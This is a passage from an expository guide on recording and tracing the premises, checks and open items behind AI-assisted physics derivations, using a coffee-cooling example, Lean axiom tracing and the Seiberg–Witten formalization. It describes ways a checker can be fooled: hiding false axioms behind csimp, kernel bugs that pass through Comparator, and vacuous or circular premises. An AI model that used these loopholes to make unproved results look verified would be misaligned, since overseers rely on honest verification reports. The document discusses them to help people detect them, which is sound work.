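Integrating then gives the logarithm of u and, from that, the exponential. But the division has lost the solution u = 0, which satisfies the original equation because coffee at room temperature stays there. The divided equation is undefined at u = 0. SymPy simplifies u/u to 1 whether or not u can be zero, so its output doesn't show that a solution was lost.

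| Field | Square root | Cancelled factor |
|---|---|---|
| Before | √(x²) | −(G/C)u / u |
| After | x | −G/C |
| Declared domain | x real | u real; G and C positive |
| Side condition | x ≥ 0 | u ≠ 0 |
| Why it holds here | From 90 °C to 60 °C, x runs from 70 to 40. | From 90 °C to 60 °C, u runs from 70 to 40. |
| Software | Name, version, command | Name, version, command |

The condition and the reason it holds need separate fields because one can fail without the other. If a later question concerns coffee that starts at room temperature, the algebra still holds for every nonzero u, but the reason in the table no longer applies. If a condition takes substantial work to establish, a ledger entry with its own label is better than a field.

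### Computing, deducing and assuming

Labelling by hand is slow, and two systems have automated parts of it. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates a model's reasoning into typed steps and checks each step according to its type. In a computing step, the model must give an executable expression, which software runs again and compares with the claimed value. A deducing step names its premises and a rule of inference, and a second model judges whether the conclusion follows. For an assuming step, the second model judges only whether the assumption is consistent with the problem's context. A separate model call extracts this context from the question without seeing the reasoning, so that it cannot add context that would justify a mistake. When a check fails, the original model gets the location of the error and tries again, up to five times.

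With Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking in every role, the system raised accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems from 83 to 90 per cent, a gain of two problems. Success at planning a robot's route rose from 60 to 89 per cent. On puzzles about family relationships, accuracy rose from 36 to 70 per cent, but a simpler method, in which the model wrote questions to check its own draft, did equally well. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the software checks with model judgments, accuracy fell from 90 to 83 per cent in mathematics and from 82 to 77 per cent on the longest routes, but hardly changed on the shortest. Software checks seem to help most with long or computational problems, although the difference in mathematics was again only two problems.

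In a separate test on school-level word problems, the checker also accepted 9.7 per cent of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4 per cent of sound ones. None of the experiments involved physics. VeryTrace also combines all its checks into one true-or-false verdict, which discards the information an overseer most needs: which steps software reran and which a model only rated as plausible. In the coffee problem, "G is constant" could pass as an assumption consistent with the question and still be false for an open cup.

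*Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) focuses on premises. Before solving a problem, the model lists what it needs to know and marks each item as given, inferred or missing. An audit then marks each item again as supported or missing, using only the question and its clear implications, and these marks override the first ones. The model answers using only the supported items. If something essential is missing, it must give a conditional answer or explain why it cannot give an exact one.

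Abdaljalil and colleagues tested three small models on three sets of arithmetic word problems. Mistral-7B scored 48, 64 and 74 per cent, between four and eight points above ordinary step-by-step prompting. Phi-3.5, the strongest of the three, improved only marginally. These figures measure correct answers, not how often the audit labelled a premise correctly. A proof shows that no unsupported premise enters the reasoning if the audit is perfect, but the audit is a model's judgment with no outside source to check against.

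Unlike most word problems, physics questions often leave out facts needed to solve them. The coffee question gives only two of the facts behind its result, 90 °C and 60 °C. A strict audit would mark the room's temperature, the cup's shape and the rate of heat loss as missing, but a physics ledger has to keep them because there is no answer without them. The ledger can use "given", "inferred" and "missing" to record where each premise came from, next to the label that records how it was checked. "Supported" would be a misleading label, because the question can fully support a premise that is false.

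### When a label expires

A label applies to one exact statement in one context, and it expires when either changes. Wong and colleagues keep two records for this purpose: a permanent history of every certificate, and an active list of those that may still serve as premises. The active list changes by the rule

active(new) = (active(old) minus everything that depends on what changed) plus new passes

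Suppose the overseer rejects A6 and decides that heat does leave through the base of the cup. D1 depends on A6, and D2, D3, D4 and N1 depend on D1, so all five labels expire. An entry can still be correct after its label expires. D2 to D4 use the symbol G without its value, so they pass again when someone reruns the checks, but N1 changes from 22 minutes to 17. The rule works only if the ledger lists every dependency. If N1 did not list A6 or anything that depends on it, the figure of 22 minutes would keep its label.

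A label can also become outdated when the software changes. If a step passed in a version of Lean with a known kernel bug, its label should go back to "unchecked" until a repaired version has accepted the proof. A "failed" label should also go back to "unchecked" when the step's wording changes, since a counterexample to the old wording may not apply to the new one.

Evidence can go out of date even if nobody edits the ledger. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity*, propose that every piece of evidence carry a date after which someone must renew it. They reviewed 62 design decisions in two of their own software projects and found that the evidence for 14 had expired within two months. In 12 of those 14 cases, the teams had noticed only during an incident or a rewrite. The count depends on expiry dates they set themselves,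 and software changes faster than physics. An expiry date makes more sense for a measurement, a citation of a preprint or a person's acceptance than for algebra, which does not become invalid over time.

A label must also stay attached to its statement when the statement is reused. Xu and colleagues' system stored useful lemmas in a library for later proof attempts, and 24 of the 93 lemmas came from reviews that had rejected a proof. Some of these held only under a premise that a reviewer had assumed in order to derive a contradiction, but in the library they looked like established results.

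### The weakest necessary step

An overseer also wants a label for the whole result. Tian and Narayanan base it on the "weakest indispensable link". If someone reduces a theorem to a finite computation and certifies the computation, but nobody has checked the reduction, the theorem remains provisional. Gilda and Gilda give a numerical version, in which a conclusion's reliability is that of its least reliable support. A conclusion with supports rated 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30 is therefore rated 0.30, whereas the average, 0.72, would obscure the weak support.

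As an upper limit, the rule is sound. If a result needs every step, then

P(all steps hold) ≤ the smallest P(step holds)

The lowest probability among the steps can be too high an estimate for the whole derivation, because a long derivation can be doubtful even when no single step looks doubtful. For example, if ten necessary steps each have an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), but the minimum is still 95 per cent.

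The labels do not form a single scale either. A kernel proof of D4 and a physicist's acceptance of A7 check different things, so neither can replace the other. It is safer to give the result no label stronger than its necessary steps allow, and to name the steps that limit the label. For the 22-minute figure, that means naming A7, along with the contrary measurements, and the assumptions nobody has reviewed.

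The opposite objection, which Gilda and Gilda accept, is that the rule ignores corroboration. If two independent derivations each have an 80 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96 per cent. The result then no longer depends on a weak step in one derivation, because the other does not use it. This holds only if the derivations are actually independent. If they share a premise, the result can be no better supported than that premise, however many derivations use it. Eigner and colleagues look for tools that rest on different grounds, such as formal proof and numerical computation, but note that independently written programs are known to fail in correlated ways.

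The two coffee agents do not qualify for the exception, because both assumed a constant rate of heat loss. A thermometer measurement would qualify. If someone filled the Claude agent's cup with coffee at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C and measured 60 °C after 22 minutes, the time would have support that did not depend on A7. The measurement would justify the figure for that cup in that room, but A7 would remain as doubtful as before for any other cup or room.

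## Tracing a result back to everything it assumes

A label for the 22-minute figure has to list the steps that limit it. A careful reader could find those steps by eye among twelve entries. A long derivation needs software, but the software applies a simple rule.

### Collecting the open items

An open item is anything that still needs a check or a decision, such as a premise nobody has reviewed, an inconclusive step or a side condition nobody has confirmed. The open items of a step are its own together with those of every step it uses:

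open(s) = own(s) ∪ open(d₁) ∪ … ∪ open(dₙ)

Here own(s) is the set of open items that arise at step s itself, and d₁ to dₙ are the entries that s depends on. The symbol ∪ merges sets, so an item that reaches s by two routes appears only once.

The software starts with the entries that depend on nothing, then processes each remaining entry once it has finished everything that entry uses. If some entries are left and each depends on another unfinished one, the derivation is circular, and the software should report the circle instead of a list. It should also store each finished list. In a forum discussion between Miller and Wieser (2025) about checks on Lean's mathematical library, Wieser pointed out that tracing each theorem separately repeats the same work, so one pass over the whole library takes much less computation.

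In the coffee example, A1, A3 and A5 count as closed because the human reviewer accepted them. A2, A4 and A6 are open because nobody has reviewed them, and A7 is open because the reviewer's acceptance conflicts with Condoret's measurements. We assume that every later entry has passed its own check.

| Entry | Check on this entry | Depends on | Own open items | All open items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
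| A2: one temperature throughout | None | None | A2 | A2 |
| A4: coffee stores heat as water does | None | None | A4 | A4 |
| A6: no heat leaves through the base | None | None | A6 | A6 |
| A7: constant heat loss per degree | Accepted, but measurements disagree | None | A7 | A7 |
| D1: cooling equation | Another model found no error | A1, A2, A4–A7 | None | A2, A4, A6, A7 |
| D2: exponential solution | Passed symbolically | D1 | None | A2, A4, A6, A7 |
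| D3: no other solution | Cited theorem compared with this case | D1 | None | A2, A4, A6, A7 |
| D4: formula for the time | Passed symbolically | D2, D3 | None | A2, A4, A6, A7 |
| N1: about 22 minutes | A script repeated the arithmetic | A3–A7, D4 | None | A2, A4, A6, A7 |

None of the entries from D1 to N1 has an open item of its own, but N1 depends on four open premises. A2 is the easiest to overlook because the rows for D2, D3, D4 and N1 do not list it as a dependency. It enters at D1, and the 22-minute figure depends on it through steps that have all passed. If the coffee in an unstirred cup settled into warm and cool layers, the top would reach 60 °C later than the bottom, and no single cooling time would describe the cup.

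Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) describes a richer version of this bookkeeping. A TMS, or truth maintenance system, records why a program reached each conclusion, so that the program can withdraw the conclusion when an assumption fails. De Kleer's system stores a separate set of assumptions for each way of deriving a conclusion. When a step uses two conclusions, the system merges every set for one with every set for the other. It then discards any merged set that is contradictory or that contains all of another set.

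Separate lists of assumptions matter when a result has independent support, such as a thermometer measurement of the 22-minute figure. A single merged list would wrongly suggest that the figure needs both the measurement and A1 to A7, when either is enough. The number of lists can grow very fast, but most derivations reach their result in only one way and need only one list.

### Reading Lean's list

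According to the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, Lean's built-in command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. Lean finds these dependencies in the proof itself, so an author cannot leave one out by forgetting to declare it. The list also reveals unfinished proofs, because the placeholder `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything.

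Lean's editor shows a double blue tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, but the Lean Language Reference warns that the tick appears even if the theorem relies on a lemma whose proof is missing.

Here is an invented output for a theorem about the coffee, with one axiom per line:

```
'coffee_time' depends on axioms:
  [propext,
   Classical.choice,
   Quot.sound,
   sorryAx,
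   constant_heat_loss,
   log_bound._native.native_decide.ax_1]
```

| Line | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| propext | Two statements that imply each other count as equal. | Nothing; this is standard in Lean. |
| Classical.choice | If a collection is not empty, a proof may pick a member of it. | Nothing; standard. |
| Quot.sound | When a proof groups related objects together, related objects become equal. | Nothing; standard. |
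| sorryAx | Some proof that the theorem relies on is unfinished. | Find the gap. Until someone fills it, the theorem is not proved. |
| constant_heat_loss | An author declared this axiom. | Read its exact statement, since the name proves nothing, and decide whether it holds for this cup. |
| log_bound._native.native_decide.ax_1 | In a lemma called log_bound, Lean compiled and ran a program and accepted its answer. | Look up the statement and decide whether to trust the compiler for it. |

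The last line exists because some calculations are too slow for the kernel. The native_decide command compiles a yes-or-no question into machine code, runs the code and, if the answer is yes, asserts the result as an axiom. The proof then depends on Lean's entire compiler, which is far larger than the kernel.

Until early 2026, the list gave less detail about such calculations. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) shows the output for one theorem before and after a change to Lean. The old list contained two general entries, Lean.ofReduceBool and Lean.trustCompiler, which would have been the same for one calculation or fifty. The new list has a separate entry for each calculation, and clicking an entry in the editor leads to the command that created it. The change arrived in March with Lean 4.29.0 (Lean Language Reference, 2026). An overseer may still see the old names in reports from earlier versions.

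### Finding where an assumption comes in

If sorryAx appears in the list, a proof is unfinished somewhere, but the list does not show where. In *Tracking axioms*, Dillies (2024) describes having nearly proved a large theorem in a project still full of small placeholders, and wanting to know which ones the theorem used so as to fill those first. Another Lean user, Henrik Böving, replied with a short program that starts at the theorem, looks up everything the proof mentions, and repeats this for each item it has not yet visited. The program records the name of every item it finds that uses sorryAx directly. Böving warned that the search requires a great deal of computation for theorems deep inside a large library.

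Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, now includes such a search. *Tracking uses of sorry* documents the command `#print sorries`, which lists the placeholders behind a theorem or a whole file and links to each one. According to the documentation, if several declarations contain unlabelled placeholders, the command may report only the first declaration that uses one, so whoever fills that gap should run the command again.

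gonzalgo, a tool that Vince Gonzalez released in 2026, finds the shortest path from a theorem to an axiom. It marks each link on the path as belonging to a statement or to a proof. A different proof may avoid a link that belongs to a proof, but removing one that belongs to a statement changes what the theorem says. The tool's documentation includes a small project in which Lean gives one warning about a placeholder while two theorems depend on it.

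Gonzalez's measurements of Mathlib show how far a single assumption can spread. Of 532,605 theorems, 324,808 depend on Classical.choice, but only 144 declarations in the library use it directly. That axiom is harmless for most purposes, but a doubtful premise can spread the same way. A reader who looked only at each theorem's own proof would almost never see it.

A traced list can also be longer than it needs to be. Gonzalez found 280 declarations that depended on the axiom Classical.choice only because of an avoidable detail in their proofs. In 276 of them, the detail came from omega, an automated proof method that used the axiom even for elementary facts about whole numbers. Gonzalez rewrote all 280 proofs. The kernel accepted 276 of the rewritten proofs, and 275 of those no longer needed the axiom. An open item on the list is therefore an assumption of this derivation, and another derivation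 of the same result might not need it.

Once a theorem's list of axioms is acceptable, it should stay acceptable. The Lean Language Reference shows how to write the expected axioms next to the theorem, so that Lean reports an error if a library update adds a new one.

### Physlib's compulsory marks

Few readers run a tracing command, so Physlib, a library of physics written in Lean, puts the warning on the result itself. In June 2025 the library contained no unfinished proofs. Tooby-Smith (2025), in *sorryful_lemma?*, proposed admitting some, provided that authors marked them "sorryful". An automatic check enforces the rule that

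a result has the mark "sorryful" if and only if it depends on sorryAx

The "only if" half keeps the marks up to date, because when somebody completes a proof, its mark becomes an error and the author has to remove it. The "if" half also covers inherited gaps. Suppose one lemma about electric fields has a placeholder, and a second lemma has a complete proof that uses the first. The second lemma needs the mark too, because it depends on sorryAx through the first.

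Physlib already had a format for unfinished results, but it could not hold a partial proof, and nobody could use those results to derive others. With the new mark, an experienced physicist can write down a chain of statements and leave the proofs to others, who can use the later statements in the meantime. The library's website generates a public to-do list from the code, which readers can filter for unfinished results. The main drawback is that the automatic checks take somewhat longer.

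In July 2025 Tooby-Smith announced a second mark, "pseudo", to be used if and only if a result depends on Lean.ofReduceBool, the axiom that then recorded trust in the compiler. Since Lean 4.29.0, native_decide has instead used a new axiom for each calculation, so a check that looks only for the old name would leave new compiler-dependent results unmarked. Any ledger that relies on searching for assumptions by name can fail in the same way when the software changes.

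### Rocq, Isabelle, HOL4 and Dafny

Other proof assistants also trace assumptions, but they differ in what they count. The Print Assumptions command in Rocq, formerly Coq, lists the axioms and unfinished proofs behind a theorem. If there are none, it prints "Closed under the global context". Rocq also lets an author open a section and declare premises that hold throughout it. While the section is open, Print Assumptions lists those premises. When the author closes the section, Rocq turns the premises into hypotheses of the theorems that use them. Print Assumptions then no longer lists them, although the theorems still depend on them.

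In Isabelle, an oracle is a program, such as a computer algebra system, whose answers Isabelle accepts as theorems without proof. The command thm_oracles lists every oracle used to derive a theorem. Isabelle treats "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, as an oracle, so the list also shows unfinished proofs. It does not show axioms that an author has declared.

HOL4 attaches a tag to each theorem, recording any oracles the theorem depends on. When an inference combines several theorems, HOL4 merges their tags. This is the union rule again, but HOL4 applies it while building the proof, so nobody has to run a trace afterwards.

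Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its audit command scans a program for assumptions, such as lemmas declared to be axioms and guarantees about code that Dafny cannot inspect. The command reports where each assumption is, but not which results depend on it. An overseer who must accept or reject one result would need that dependency information, which Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL4 provide.

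### What the lists leave out

Lean's list contains only axioms, so it omits premises that are written as hypotheses of the theorem. Suppose an author declares an axiom, A7, that the rate of heat loss per degree is constant, and uses it to prove the formula for the cooling time. If the author then deletes A7 and states the same assumption as a hypothesis of the theorem, `#print axioms` no longer lists it, even though the formula depends on it as much as before.

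The revised version is usually better because its condition is visible in the theorem, and a false hypothesis cannot affect unrelated theorems as a false axiom can. Lean requires anyone who uses the theorem to either prove that the rate is constant or assume it as a hypothesis of their own theorem, so every unproved hypothesis ends up in the statement of the final theorem. A report therefore has to list both the axioms the final theorem depends on and its hypotheses. This also applies to a project that keeps its own list of physical postulates, as Douglas does.

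Hypotheses can be hard to spot when an author includes them in the definition of a term. If an author defines a cooling model as one that loses heat at a constant rate, a theorem that begins "for every cooling model" can depend on that assumption without stating it. Whoever writes the report has to state such hypotheses explicitly.

*Computational Complexity of Physical Counting* (Simas, 2026) combines both kinds of record. It states the hypotheses of its complexity theorems explicitly in Lean, and a machine-generated ledger lists the conditions each result depends on. The format is worth copying, but it does not ensure that the physics is sound. Simas presents the finite speed of signals as a consequence of the law of non-contradiction, but the argument also assumes that a signal advances in separate steps, each taking some time, which is a premise about signals and not a law of logic.

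The list also omits definitions. If an author defines G as the heat loss through the side and top of the cup, that definition contains A6, the premise that no heat leaves through the base, and A6 does not appear among the axioms or hypotheses.

Sometimes the list has also omitted axioms that belonged on it. Wieser (2025), in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, demonstrated this with a few lines of code. When a theorem states that two functions are equal, marking it "csimp" lets Lean's compiler replace one with the other, which is usually faster. Wieser defined "one" as 1 and "bad_one" as 2, declared a false axiom, and used it to "prove" that they were equal. With that theorem marked csimp, the compiler put 2 in place of "one", and native_decide "proved" that one equals 2. #print axioms reported only Lean.ofReduceBool, not the false axiom.

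As a remedy, Kim Morrison suggested forbidding unusual axioms in csimp theorems, while Wieser preferred a warning. Morrison thought the warning should not cover "sorry" placeholders, but Wieser objected that someone could then hide one behind a csimp theorem and conclude that the result was complete. The discussion ended when Wieser filed the problem as issue 7463, with no fix recorded.

The new format for native calculations should make the problem easier to notice. In Wieser's example, a reader who looks up the calculation's own axiom should find the false claim that one equals 2. But the procedure in Lean's documentation has no step for collecting the axioms behind csimp theorems, so the list of axioms could still omit the cause. An overseer who relies on native calculations can run Wieser's example on their version of Lean.

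The developers did fix another bug. According to release notes in the Lean Language Reference, Lean had failed to collect axioms that other axioms referred to, so its list could leave out Lean.trustCompiler. Rute (2025) recommended that an independent checker not rely on #print axioms at all, because the command is part of Lean's user interface and may have bugs. Rute's proposed tool would work from exported proofs and report the axioms behind each result separately.

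Even a complete list cannot expose an error in the kernel. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture contained no "sorry". The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that an attacker could exploit the bug even through Comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors. An independently written checker, nanoda, had a different bug instead, and the discoverer showed that a single proof could exploit both.

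### Tracing without a kernel

A ledger for a derivation checked only by computer algebra can use the same union rule, but a person or a model has to write the "depends on" column, and the software does not ensure that it is complete. A missing link makes a result look better supported than it is. Gonzalez found that this can happen even in Lean. With one setting left at its default, a program that extracts dependencies from Lean 4.32 gets the statements of theorems but none of their proofs. The output looks normal, but the library appears to assume less than it does. The tool gonzalgo therefore rejects any file that contains no proofs.

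An empty cell in the "depends on" column could mean that the entry depends on nothing or that nobody filled it in. gonzalgo's rule for its own reports is never to record an unmeasured quantity as zero, and a ledger can do the same by writing either "none" or "unknown". "Unknown" then counts as an open item and carries over to every result that uses the entry.

The ledger should treat the algebra software roughly as Isabelle treats an oracle. Each symbolic check that passes adds its own open item, such as "SymPy reduced this difference to zero", listed with the software version and side conditions. The item closes if someone checks the step independently, and the side conditions close when an earlier entry establishes them. An overseer who trusts SymPy for routine algebra can accept all such items together, but the report must still list them.

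To catch undeclared dependencies, each step can run in a fresh session that loads only the entries it declares. If the script for N1 uses the cup's radius without declaring A3, it stops with an error because the radius has no value. This works only for premises that appear in the algebra. A5, the assumption that the mug stores no heat, normally appears nowhere, because the author simply leaves the mug out. The remedy is to give a neglected effect a symbol and set it to zero:

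C = C(coffee) + C(mug), with C(mug) = 0 by A5

A script that calculates C must now load A5. The heat loss through the base can likewise have its own symbol, set to zero by A6.

Numbers typed directly into a script can still hide a premise. The 7/4 in the cooling formula is (90 − 20)/(60 − 20), so it contains the room temperature from A1. If somebody changes A1 to 22 °C but the script still contains 7/4, the answer stays at 22 minutes when it should rise to about 23. So every number should come from a ledger entry or from a formula that uses one.

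A simple test is to change each input in turn, rerun the whole calculation and compare the results with the ledger. If changing the heat loss through the base (A6) alters the cooling time, but the trace from the cooling time does not lead to A6, a link is missing. If the trace does lead to the room temperature (A1), but changing that temperature alters nothing, the calculation may be using a typed number instead. An input can also cancel out legitimately, so somebody has to check each mismatch.

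The ledger can then apply a fixed standard before anyone reads the result. Comparator takes a list of permitted axioms, which in its documented example contains only Lean's three standard ones. A physics ledger could list the open items that the overseer has agreed to accept for the question at hand, and hold back any result that depends on any other open item. For the coffee, an overseer might accept A4, that coffee stores heat as water does, and ask for a decision on A2, A6 and A7. Whoever compiles the "depends on" column would need to take particular care with A2, the assumption that the coffee has one temperature throughout. This assumption is built into the symbol T, so there is no number to change or value to leave undefined, and only a person or model reading D1 can notice that the equation depends on it.

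## Checking that the listed premises say what they should

A premise can appear in the ledger, and in the trace of every result that uses it, and still constrain nothing. Suppose a model replaces A7, the assumption of constant heat loss per degree, with a more cautious entry: "At every moment there is a number G such that the coffee loses heat at the rate G(T − 20)." This looks like the law of cooling, but it is true of any cup that is not exactly at room temperature, because you can always find G by dividing the rate of heat loss by T − 20. Even hot coffee being heated further in a microwave has a G, though a negative one. The premise is vacuous, meaning that it is true whatever the physics. The useful version requires G to be the same at every temperature, which can be false, as Condoret's measurements on an open cup showed.

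A premise can also be true but too weak. "The coffee never gets warmer" rules out reheating in the microwave but doesn't determine how long the coffee takes to cool. Or a premise can restate the conclusion, such as "the coffee takes (C/G) ln(7/4) to reach 60 °C". A proof assistant accepts all of these premises because it checks only what follows from them.

### The Seiberg–Witten solution in Lean

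Douglas met most of these problems while formalizing the Seiberg–Witten solution, a celebrated result from 1994. It concerns a relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force that has supersymmetry, a symmetry between matter particles and force particles. This theory has a continuous family of lowest-energy states, labelled by a complex number u. In each state the low-energy physics resembles electromagnetism, with an interaction strength, or coupling, that depends on u. Seiberg and Witten argued that the exact coupling comes from the geometry of the curve

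y² = (x² − u)² − Λ⁴

where Λ sets the theory's energy scale. At u = Λ² and u = −Λ² the curve is singular, and in the physics a charged particle becomes massless.

Physicists trust the solution because independent calculations agree with it. Douglas considers a rigorous proof out of reach because it would first require a rigorous construction of the quantum theory. The formalization therefore proves that if certain physical postulates hold, then in the simplest case, called SU(2), the coupling exists and is unique up to a change in which charges count as electric and which as magnetic.

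The proof relies on two separate lists of premises. The physical postulates, H0 to H7, are hypotheses of the theorems. The mathematical axioms are classical results that Lean's library does not yet contain, such as Jacobi's inversion theorem for elliptic functions. The SU(2) case has five axioms, and none may use a physical term, so a mathematician can compare them with a textbook without knowing any physics. A dictionary connects the two vocabularies. For example, the Lean object `SymplecticReframing` stands for the exchange of electric and magnetic descriptions.

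| Postulate | In plain terms | Problem with an early version |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | At low energy the theory reduces to a form of electromagnetism with a lattice of possible charges. | The coupling had a single value at each u, which forces it to be constant, as in a theory without interactions. |
| H1 | One function, the prepotential F, determines the coupling, and kinetic energy is positive. | None reported |
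| H2 | The low-energy description breaks down where a charged particle becomes massless. | A charge of zero qualified, and its mass is always zero. |
| H3 | Circling such a point in u changes the charges by a definite rule. | It required only that a rule of this form exist, and one always does. |
| H4 | Different choices of "electric" and "magnetic" describe the same physics. | None reported |
| H5 | A discrete symmetry maps the singular points to each other. | Doing nothing counted as a symmetry. |
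| H6 | Where the interaction is weak, F has a prescribed form. | Any F fitted. |
| H7 | Changing Λ changes F in a prescribed way. | None reported |

Lean accepted the vacuous versions. An outside reviewer found the problem with H0, and Douglas found others by checking whether something trivial could satisfy each postulate.

### A postulate that fitted everything

H6 is the most instructive of these because it looked substantial. For SU(2) it states that

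F(a) = F₀(a) + F₁(a) + c₁(a)Λ⁴ + c₂(a)Λ⁸ + …

Here a is a coordinate on the family of lowest-energy states, F₀ is the classical part, F₁ is the first quantum correction, and the remaining terms are called instanton corrections. The early version required the coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on to be smooth functions of a, in the sense of complex analysis, and nothing more. But then, for any F at all, one can choose

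c₁(a) = (F(a) − F₀(a) − F₁(a)) / Λ⁴

and set every other coefficient to zero. The first coefficient absorbs whatever is left over, so the formula always holds.

The early version had left out a piece of physics, which is that the coefficients do not depend on Λ. A statement about a single value of Λ cannot express this directly. Douglas recovered it from the way F scales. If Λ and a both grow by a factor t, then F grows by t². Each term in the series has to grow by the same factor, so

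c_k(ta) · t^(4k) = t² · c_k(a), which gives c_k(ta) = t^(2−4k) · c_k(a)

The first coefficient must therefore be a number divided by a², the second a number divided by a⁶, and so on. H6 now leaves one unknown number in each term instead of an unknown function.

The cautious cooling law fails for the same reason as the early H6. In both, someone can choose a quantity after seeing the data, although the physics requires one choice that works in every case. Douglas's rule from the H6 episode is to ask, for each premise that contains "there exists", what prevents someone from working out the object backwards from the thing it should constrain.

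### True at 40 digits and still inadequate

Douglas also ran 278 numerical checks, in nine groups, using software that shared no code with the Lean project. The checks calculated values to between 30 and 40 digits. Some tested the assumed mathematical identities, and others confirmed where the curve is singular. One group determined which of six candidate formulas relates the curve to u, so the project did not have to take the formula from the literature. Two disagreements turned out to be errors in the checking software.

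These checks can expose a false axiom, but they do not show whether an axiom is strong enough. One proposed set of axioms about elliptic integrals passed 62 checks at 40 digits, and a language model instructed to look for faults still found three gaps:

- The axioms provided a suitable value at each point, but no way of choosing the values so that they varied smoothly.
- They omitted limits at the boundary that later proofs needed.
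- They did not specify which of several transformations belonged to which singular point.

Square roots illustrate the first gap. The statement "Every positive x has a number y with y² = x" passes any numerical test. But it allows y to be positive at one x and negative at another, so it does not guarantee a continuous square-root function. Douglas corrected the axioms and had them reviewed again before accepting them. The project now checks separately whether a statement has a proof, whether it matches its source, and whether the intended theorems follow from it.

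Physical postulates can be too weak as well. Seiberg and Witten assumed that a particle becomes massless at exactly two values of u. Douglas found that, within a standard class of curves, the rules for circling these points, together with positivity, also allow 14 such points. The numerical audit includes an explicit example. Only the scaling rules in H7 reduce the number to two.

### The conclusion among the premises

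Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *AxQM*, turned a standard textbook on quantum computing into 1,019 statements for AI systems to prove in Lean. They also describe errors that Lean cannot detect. Their simplest example is an exercise about a particle that starts from rest and has constant acceleration a. A formalization can define the distance travelled as at²/2 and then "prove" that it equals at²/2. The coffee version, invented here, is just as easy to write:

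```
noncomputable def coolingTime (C G : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  C / G * Real.log (7 / 4)

theorem coolingTime_formula (C G : ℝ) :
    coolingTime C G = C / G * Real.log (7 / 4) := rfl
```

The final `rfl` works because the two sides are equal by definition. The code has no placeholder or extra axiom, and its name suggests a result about cooling, but nothing in it represents the coffee, its temperature or time. A faithful version would introduce the temperature as an unknown function, require it to obey the cooling equation and start at 90 °C, and then prove when it reaches 60 °C. For the particle, the premises are that its position has second derivative a and that its position and speed are zero at the start. The whole exercise is then to derive the formula by integrating twice.

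Yin and colleagues found two further errors in an existing pair of benchmarks with 76 tasks. One is in a task about the error f(m) in simulating a quantum system in m steps. The textbook claim is that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, so a single constant K should satisfy f(m) ≤ K/m for every m. As with H6, the formal statement allowed a separate choice for each case, here a different K for each m. Choosing K = m·f(m) then satisfies the inequality even if the error never shrinks.

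The other task concerns phase estimation, a quantum algorithm that measures a property of certain special states. The goal is to determine what the algorithm's circuit does to a combination of two such states. The formal statement assumes how the circuit acts on each special state instead of constructing the circuit. The answer then follows in one step, because quantum circuits act on combinations term by term. Such an assumption is legitimate if another theorem proves it or if the report presents the result as conditional, but it is an error to present the one remaining step as a proof about the algorithm.

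Yin and colleagues tried to keep such errors out of their own benchmark, but they do not claim to have succeeded and ask physicists to inspect it. They argue that physics is more prone to these errors than mathematics because physics texts use the same words for a physical object and for the mathematical object that models it. For example, a definition called "distance travelled" sounds right even if it defines something else.

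### A stability condition that was wrong for twenty years

Published premises need the same scrutiny. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to add a standard result to the library Physlib. The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs field, and a popular extension has two. The potential V gives the energy of each combination of field values. It must be stable, meaning bounded from below, because otherwise the theory has no lowest-energy state.

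One can describe the two fields by their overall size K, which is never negative, and a direction k, a vector with three components and length at most 1. The potential then becomes

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k)

where J₂ and J₄ depend only on the direction. A widely cited paper from 2006, by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel, held that V is stable exactly when every direction satisfies one of two conditions: either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This sounds right, because it guarantees that V has a lower limit along every direction. But the limit can differ from one direction to another, and the limits may have no common floor.

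Tooby-Smith found a potential for which this happens, with J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². It meets the 2006 condition, because J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, and then k₂ has to be zero too. Where J₂ is negative and J₄ positive, the lowest value of V along a direction is −J₂²/(4J₄). Take the directions k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0). The lowest value is then

−sin²θ / (4(1 − cos θ)²) = −¼ cot²(θ/2)

At θ = 60° this is −0.75, at 10° about −33, and at 1° about −3,300. It falls without limit as θ approaches zero, so the potential is unstable. At θ = 0 itself V is zero, so checking one direction at a time doesn't reveal the instability. Tooby-Smith's corrected condition requires that J₄ is never negative and that a single constant c, the same for all directions, satisfies J₂² ≤ 4c·J₄ wherever J₂ is negative.

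The practical consequences are probably small. The error affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable. Many physicists consider only the J₄ part when they discuss stability, and the error does not affect their conclusions. Tooby-Smith also does not expect it to make much difference to the paper's other results, such as those on particle masses.

The finding matters more as a warning about citations. A ledger entry that cited the 2006 theorem would have been false even if every condition had been carefully matched. Random numerical tests would probably have missed the error too, because a potential chosen at random almost never lies exactly on the boundary. As far as Tooby-Smith knows, this is the first non-trivial error in a physics paper found through formalization. One case cannot establish an error rate, but the error was in one of the first research papers that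 anyone tried to formalize, and Tooby-Smith had chosen that paper because an error seemed unlikely.

### Four tests for a premise

These cases suggest four questions to ask about each premise in a ledger:

1. Does something trivial satisfy it?
2. Does the proof still work without it?
3. Does a known correct case satisfy it?
4. Does a known wrong case violate it?

Trivial candidates include zero, a transformation that changes nothing, an empty collection, and a constant chosen after the fact. Software can help with the search. *Beyond LLM Judge* adds a vacuity check to its review of formal statements, which includes testing whether Lean's simplest proof methods can prove a statement. On three existing datasets, the check flagged 39 statements, of which 21 were false alarms. Some legitimate statements are true by definition, so a person has to look at each flag.

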